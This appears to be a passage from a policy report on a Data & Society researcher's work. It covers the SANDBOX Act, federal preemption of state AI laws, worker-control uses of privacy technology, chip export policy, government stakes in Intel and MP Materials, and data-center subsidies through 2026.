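On September 10, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, proposed loosening federal rules instead. His SANDBOX Act would create a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test products while the government waives or modifies some rules. It left state laws alone. The process would work like this:

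1. A company tells the government which federal rule it wants waived or changed. It must explain why the benefits of its product outweigh foreseeable risks, including risks to health, safety and people's finances, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*.
2. The agency responsible for the rule has 90 days to decide and can get one 30-day extension. If it misses the deadline, it counts as having no objection, as LegisLetter's *S. 2750* explains.
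3. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy manages the waivers. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that this office could also override the heads of agencies.
4. A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for ten years in all. It must report incidents and tell the public that the test is temporary.
5. The whole program ends after 12 years unless Congress renews it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.

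Cruz argued that old federal regulations kept people from using AI in new ways. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Will AI’s Future be American?*, he called a sandbox an alternative to the "inflexible and often ineffective" way government usually oversees industry. Old regulations are a real problem because a rule may require a person to do a check that software now does better, and an agency can take years to rewrite it. Cruz also wanted a law because "executive orders can only go so far." The James Madison Institute, which supports the bill, notes that Arizona and Utah have used sandboxes to look for cheaper ways of providing legal services.

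Chen and Janet Haven, the institute's executive director, criticized the bill in The Hill on September 23. In excerpts quoted by Data & Society, they called it a "liability shield for the tech industry" and a "free pass". The article's headline included the phrase "dangerous self-regulation".

The term "liability shield" is not literally accurate, because under the bill companies with waivers could still face civil and criminal liability for harm their products cause. But a waiver would protect a company from penalties for breaking the waived rule. It could also make lawsuits harder to win, because American courts often treat breaking a safety rule as evidence of negligence, and an injured person could no longer use a violation of the waived rule as that evidence.

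The charge of self-regulation describes the bill more accurately. The company writes the first account of its own risks, and if an agency doesn't respond within 90 days, that counts in the company's favor. Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* made the same complaint about the deadline. If agencies had lost as much expertise to DOGE as Chen said in March, some would struggle to review a complicated application in that time.

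Some supporters of sandboxes also criticized Cruz's bill. Nabil (2025) argued in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, that a sandbox should mainly help regulators learn how a technology behaves so they can write better rules. He thought the bill risked missing that purpose by focusing too narrowly on creating jobs.

### Privacy technology and control over workers

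Chen returned to labor issues in *The "Privacy" Trap*, a brief that Data & Society published on October 8 with PowerSwitch Action and Coworker, two groups that support worker organizing. Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024) credits the brief to Minsu Longiaru, Wilneida Negrón, Chen, Aiha Nguyen, Seema N. Patel and Dana Calacci, in that order.

The six argued that an employer can protect workers' personal data and still use AI to control them. In UC Law San Francisco's *Do ‘Privacy-Preserving’ Technologies Harm Workers?* (2025), Patel points to synthetic data, which companies can use to simulate and predict how workers will behave. Suppose a delivery company records how long its drivers take on each route. Software uses these records to generate artificial ones that have similar patterns but describe no real person. The company deletes the originals, uses the artificial records to estimate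 how fast drivers can work before many of them quit, and sets everyone's quota at that pace. A driver who asks to see or delete her personal data finds nothing, but she still has to meet the quota.

The tactic works less well against an individual. To predict whether a certain driver will quit, the company needs facts about that driver, which a privacy law may well cover. The gap in legal protection is widest for decisions that affect a whole workforce, such as quotas, schedules and pay rates. Chen and his colleagues had pointed out the same gap in their 2023 filing on worker surveillance.

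Patel cites a forecast that the global market for privacy-enhancing technology will grow from $2.4 billion in 2023 to $25.8 billion in 2033. The forecast covers far more than the workplace, so it is weak evidence of how many employers use these techniques on their staff.

Data & Society's *The “Privacy” Trap* proposed stronger state enforcement of existing laws and new rights over workplace technology. Patel wanted lawmakers to focus on how workers fare rather than on each new technique, and to give workers more say through unions and other organizations. A limit on delivery quotas, for example, would protect drivers whatever data the company had used. But these plans relied heavily on the states, so a broad federal ban could have blocked some of them.

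### Preemption and the sandbox in 2026

At the end of 2025, Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. They left the provision out after members of their own party opposed it. Trump then said he would act by executive order, as Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) recounts. The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

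Members of Congress began to propose federal rules in return for preempting state laws. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 ban, drafted a bill that would create a single national rulebook and a duty of care toward children, as she explained in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years. One safety group said their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

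Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar then negotiated a Senate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe ones, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text, so the scope of the override was unclear.

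This proposal addresses part of Chen and Oduro's objection because it includes a federal standard, and the federal government has expertise in testing for biological and nuclear threats that most states lack. But it could also produce the result Chen feared in his 2023 essay on AI safety. If it overrode state laws on hiring or rents, workers and tenants would lose protections in exchange for rules about a different kind of danger.

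Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the new members were more inclined toward strict regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, still wanted a federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws, as he had argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (2026). Congress had not passed such a law by the end of November.

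The SANDBOX Act had not become law, and its opponents were still campaigning against it. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* called it an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation. The idea had also appeared in the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill with "AI Innovation Labs" where companies could test AI under lighter oversight. On August 3, a coalition representing 78 organizations asked Senate leaders to remove the labs, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). Chen's Data & Society page lists nothing by him from 2026 on preemption or sandboxes.

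## Chips, geopolitics and the "Big AI State", 2024 to 2026

Besides working on rules for AI, Chen wrote about the chips, minerals and public money that the industry depends on. He wrote two magazine pieces independently, then a policy brief for Data & Society. In all three, he treats a technology industry as something governments help build and asks who benefits.

### Taiwan's chip industry

In "Semiconductor Island", a 2024 essay for Boston Review, Chen asked why Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the world's most powerful chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips designed by companies such as Nvidia and Apple. Fear of depending on an island claimed by China helped the CHIPS and Science Act pass Congress in 2022. The act committed $52.7 billion to reviving chipmaking in the United States.

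Chen traced TSMC's success back to Japanese colonial rule, while others usually credit its focus on manufacturing for other companies and its demanding managers. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895 and built ports, railways and irrigation canals so that the colony could export sugar. In 1949 the Kuomintang, the losing side in China's civil war, moved its government to Taiwan and imposed almost forty years of martial law, suppressing labor activism. The United States sent nearly $4 billion in aid between 1950 and 1967 and pressed Taiwan to produce for export. In 1976 the American company RCA agreed to transfer chip technology, and in 1987 the Taiwanese state put up 48 percent of TSMC's starting capital. Chen thought most Taiwanese had gained little from this development. They work the sixth-longest hours in the world, their real wages have barely risen since 2002, and about 6 percent of them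 belong to a union.

This history explains how Taiwan became an exporter with cheap, obedient labor better than it explains why TSMC beat everyone else at making chips. Other countries have had colonial railways, authoritarian governments and American aid without producing a company like TSMC. But two details matter for Chen's later work: RCA passed on know-how as well as finished products, and a large public stake in a company did little by itself for workers.

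### Selling chips to China

Chen wrote about American exports in *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), published by Phenomenal World, which Data & Society lists as an independent piece. It appeared three months after the White House released its AI Action Plan, a strategy for building data centers quickly and staying ahead of China.

Chen began with an apparent contradiction in that strategy. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with President Biden's limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked sales of the chip anyway, then allowed them after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump. Former security officials called the reversal "a strategic misstep". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States eased the controls because it wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

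Chen explained the reversal as a split between security officials, who want to keep advanced technology from China, and technology companies, which want customers. The two groups usually cooperate, and export controls had suited both for a time, but he thought the companies had reached the limits of what they could earn that way and were now looking abroad.

He also argued that the controls had failed to stop China's progress, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose efficient R1 model had surprised American investors in January 2025. He reasoned that DeepSeek had either built the model without restricted American chips, which meant China did not need them, or obtained the chips illegally, which meant the ban did not work.

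This dilemma tests the controls against a goal that few policies could meet. Controls can slow a rival without stopping it. If having to smuggle chips made them scarcer and more expensive, or if DeepSeek could have done more with a larger supply, the policy had some effect. The useful comparison is with what Chinese companies would have built if they could have bought chips freely, and Chen did not attempt it.

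### Leased access and the June 2026 cutoff

Chen's argument about poorer countries is more original. Developing countries once hoped that foreign technology would help them train experts, start companies and move on to more valuable work, as China did. With AI, he wrote, they get only "leased access" to platforms that someone else controls. Once a government has built such a platform into its infrastructure, switching is expensive, and the supplier can raise its prices.

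Events in June 2026 gave this argument considerable support. According to a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, and the company had to turn them off for every customer to comply. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, described the controls as temporary but said they had shocked Europe. Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, compares countries in this position to tenants on someone else's digital land.

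The same episode counts against the essay's claim that security officials had lost to the technology companies, because the government cited national security when it cut off a leading American company's paying customers. Chen was also too quick to say that open-weight models, which anyone can download, do not change the relationship. A country that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it after a cutoff. It still needs the computers and may not learn how to build the next model, but it is less dependent than a country that rents access.

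### Intervention as well as deregulation

Chen was the sole author of *The Big AI State* (2026), a brief Data & Society published on January 21. He disputed the common view that President Trump was simply deregulating AI. He acknowledged that the administration had weakened environmental rules, tried to block state AI laws and withdrawn Biden's guidance on algorithmic discrimination. But he argued that it was also practicing industrial policy, in which a government steers investment and production toward chosen sectors. It was helping to build data centers, financing exports and buying shares in companies.

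Chen objected more to the purpose of this power than to its use. He predicted that it would be disastrous for workers, communities and the environment, but he wanted a later government to redirect it rather than give it up. This separates him from free-market critics of the same policies, such as Senator Rand Paul, who called the government's purchase of Intel shares a step toward socialism.

### Derisking data centers

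Derisking means using public money, guarantees or rule changes to make investments safer for private investors. Governments usually do it where private money is scarce, as Biden's Inflation Reduction Act did for clean energy. Chen pointed out that data centers had no such shortage. Five technology companies invested about $342 billion in AI and data centers in 2025. Their main problem was electricity. American data centers used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 4 percent of national consumption, and could use 426 by 2030, according to one projection.

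An executive order of July 23, 2025, directed agencies to find or create exemptions that would let data centers skip the environmental analysis federal law normally requires. Earlier orders did the same for coal and nuclear projects. The Energy Department offered four of its own sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In the July order, the White House also promised loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are advance commitments to buy a project's output, but it had given few details by the time Chen wrote. Chen reported that a less visible form of help, exempting computer equipment from Trump's tariffs, cost the government an estimated $19 billion in 2025.

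Chen believes such help makes the public share the risk but not the reward. Residents lose a chance to object before construction starts, and household electricity bills rise disproportionately. The tariff exemption is the weakest of his examples, because it is a subsidy only in comparison with importers who had to pay the new tariffs.

Supporters of the policy have a reasonable case for speed. If advanced AI matters to national security, the United States could lose an important lead while waiting years for permits. Biden, too, had ordered agencies to lease federal land for data centers. The build-out was also supporting the economy. Chen cites an estimate that, without investment in data centers and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. That estimate does not account for what other industries would have done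 with the same money and electricity. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) argues more broadly for a coalition that would strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption over one that would slow AI development.

Chen expected federal help to put local opponents of data centers at a disadvantage, but they have done better than that suggests. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, his colleague Marwick (2026) reported that ballot measures to curb data centers passed overwhelmingly in the November elections, and that the winning candidates for governor of Texas and a Senate seat in South Carolina had called for a moratorium.

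### Exporting the AI technology stack

The AI technology stack is the set of layers an AI service depends on, from chips and data centers to models and applications. A second order of July 23, 2025, set up a program to sell the whole stack abroad. Companies propose complete packages to the Commerce Department. For those it selects, the Export-Import Bank can offer loans and guarantees, and the International Development Finance Corporation can buy shares or insure a project against political risk. The government can also favor countries whose regulations suit American AI companies.

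In a passage Chen quotes, Dean Ball, the AI Action Plan's main author, wrote that the program's main purpose is to get AI data centers built in other countries. In some strategically important countries, Ball wrote, a supplier cannot get "in the door at all" without subsidized finance, and in others the money speeds up construction. Chen's own evidence supports the point about speed, since about half of the data centers that foreign investors have announced outside the United States and China since 2022 are still under construction. The order adds a security goal of making other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

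Chen replied that this moves investors' risks onto the government. He also objected to selling the stack as a package, because a country might want American chips but not American models. He argued that dependence at every layer would let Washington gather information, cut off access or demand changes in policy. He wrote this five months before the order to Anthropic, which must have made the American offer harder to sell.

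Chen did not say what a country should do if its only alternative to an American offer comes from China, which has brokered deals for data centers and telecommunications networks in Latin America for years. In the Phenomenal World essay, he called the choice between American and Chinese infrastructure "beside the point". That is hard to accept from the buyer's side, because a government with two bidders can demand better terms from both, including some of the training and technology transfer that Chen wants.

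### The Intel and MP Materials stakes

In August 2025 the U.S. government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, paying about $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company. The money came from the CHIPS Act, which Congress had designed around grants and loans. Intel promised to keep delivering chips to the Defense Department, but the government got no seat on Intel's board.

Chen sees influence over a company's decisions as the main benefit of owning shares. A government director could question a plan to close a factory or buy back shares. Without a board seat or any conditions, the public had taken on an owner's risk and left the decisions to others. He called this "a missed opportunity", but added that the government might still get its way by threatening to sell its shares.

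The public does, however, gain when Intel's share price rises. Each $10 increase adds about $4.3 billion to the value of the government's stake. If the money had been a grant, the whole gain would have gone to other shareholders. The deal therefore addresses Chen's complaint about data centers, that the public shares the risk but not the reward. He noted that the deal resembled a failed CHIPS Act amendment by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, which would have let the government take equity on taxpayers' behalf.

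The Pentagon went further with MP Materials, the largest American producer of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many advanced technologies. In July 2025 it paid $400 million for 15 percent of the company and became its largest shareholder. It also lent $150 million, guaranteed a minimum price for some products, and promised to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years at what Chen says is double the market rate. In return, MP cannot buy back its own shares. Five days later Apple committed to buy $500 million of the company's products.

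The security argument is strong here. Net imports supply about 80 percent of the rare earths the United States uses, and China, which dominates the supply, has restricted exports. A guaranteed price protects a new producer if Chinese competitors undercut it. The administration also has a reason to ask companies for so little, because every extra condition can add cost and delay. The AI Action Plan rejects "extraneous policy requirements" on publicly funded projects. Chen did not estimate how much cost or delay his own conditions would add.

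The Intel and MP deals and three others that Chen lists total about $10.2 billion. Even with the tariff exemption added, that is less than a tenth of what the five technology companies invested in 2025, although the tax write-offs Chen mentions would raise the total. He describes "massive government projects" at the start but concedes at the end that the public sums are modest for now. His evidence shows that the government is intervening in many ways, but it does not yet show that the industry depends on public money.

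### Chen's alternatives

Chen wanted industrial policy to aim instead for "socially useful innovation" that does not depend on competition with China. He suggested that when the government buys into a company, it could demand board seats, a veto over some decisions, worker representatives, neutrality toward unions, and commitments on climate and labor. These conditions continue his earlier work on labor. He also suggested publicly funding other kinds of research and running digital infrastructure as a public service.

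He presented much of this as questions for further work. He asked how much the government would have to spend to create a real alternative to the market, and whether poorer countries could use their minerals and data workers to bargain with the United States and China. He also asked whether whole sectors should become public utilities, and how a publicly owned company could avoid partisan influence each time a new president takes office.

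The last of these is the most difficult for his own proposal. In 2025, the administration whose goals Chen calls disastrous would have chosen who filled a government seat on Intel's board. Anyone who gives the state more control over companies has to expect opponents to sometimes hold that control, so the protections would need to come first. Chen also gives no example of a worker-led policy that produced an advanced technology industry. The success he had studied most closely, Taiwan's, took place under a government that suppressed labor activism, and TSMC's founder credited the country's hostility to unions, though this does not prove that repression was necessary.

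### AI's revenue and abilities in 2026

Some of Chen's doubts about the technology itself have not held up well. In the 2025 essay he called superintelligence "likely vaporware", meaning a product that is announced but never delivered. In the brief he wrote that language models "often fail at basic reasoning tasks", citing an article from June 2025. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Superintelligence would have to surpass people at far more than mathematics, but it can no longer be dismissed without an argument.

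His doubts about revenue look weaker too. Chen wrote that few people were paying for AI and that those who did often cost more to serve than they paid. He cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that investors would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products to earn a reasonable return. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, and Stratechery described Anthropic's sales to businesses as "reaching escape velocity". That revenue is substantial for two companies, but it is only about 15 percent of the J.P. Morgan figure. Chen could still be right that some of the investment will lose money, because revenue is not profit.

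His written claim that the long-term effects on productivity were unsettled has more support. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported annual productivity growth at the low end of its two-year range. An economy-wide average can miss large gains in a few occupations, but it shows no general surge yet.

The warning about a bubble depends on these doubts. If AI companies can repay their investors, they need subsidies less, and the public is less likely to have to cover losses. Chen's claim that countries adopting AI will probably see little benefit also becomes doubtful as the models improve.

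The rest of his case does not depend on AI failing. Electricity bills, local pollution and control of a company that the public partly owns matter whether or not a data center makes money. His argument about dependence becomes stronger if AI succeeds, because a country then loses more if someone cuts it off. But more capable AI also strengthens the security case for building quickly, and it brings dangers that Chen left out. His list of risks covers a market crash, jobs, the climate and the political power of a small elite, but not misuse of the models or loss of control over them, which a government with shares in the supply chain might also want to prevent.

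### Chen's work in 2026

The day after publishing the brief, Chen moderated *One Year Later* (2026), an online panel on Trump's AI agenda that Data & Society hosted and credits him with curating. The speakers were Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; Vittoria Elliott, a reporter for Wired; and the writer Edward Ongweso Jr. All three were critics of the administration, so nobody argued for its policies.

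Nelson had published a similar argument in Science a week earlier, calling the administration's approach a "rearrangement" of regulation. On the panel she also raised a concern that Chen's brief had developed less fully. An agency that writes a formal rule usually has to announce it and let the public comment, but a president who buys shares or makes a private deal with a company can avoid both steps. The dispute with Anthropic later illustrated her point. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's models to the treasury secretary, and described the government as making such decisions through "improvised channels". Axios thought a new agency with expertise in AI might be the most workable answer.

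Nelson called Chen's brief "excellent". Chen discussed it on This Machine Kills, a podcast that Ongweso co-hosts, and it appears in *Research & Policy Primers*, a reading list on a labor site run by DAIR, an AI research institute. This attention came from people who already shared much of his outlook, and it does not show that any legislator or agency has taken up his proposals.

Data & Society also lists a later article that Chen wrote with Jai Vipra, "Cloud Control: Anthropic's Defiance and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance". His staff page names him as the institute's policy director, and the most recent item on it is the January 2026 brief. The public record does not show whether he has changed posts since.
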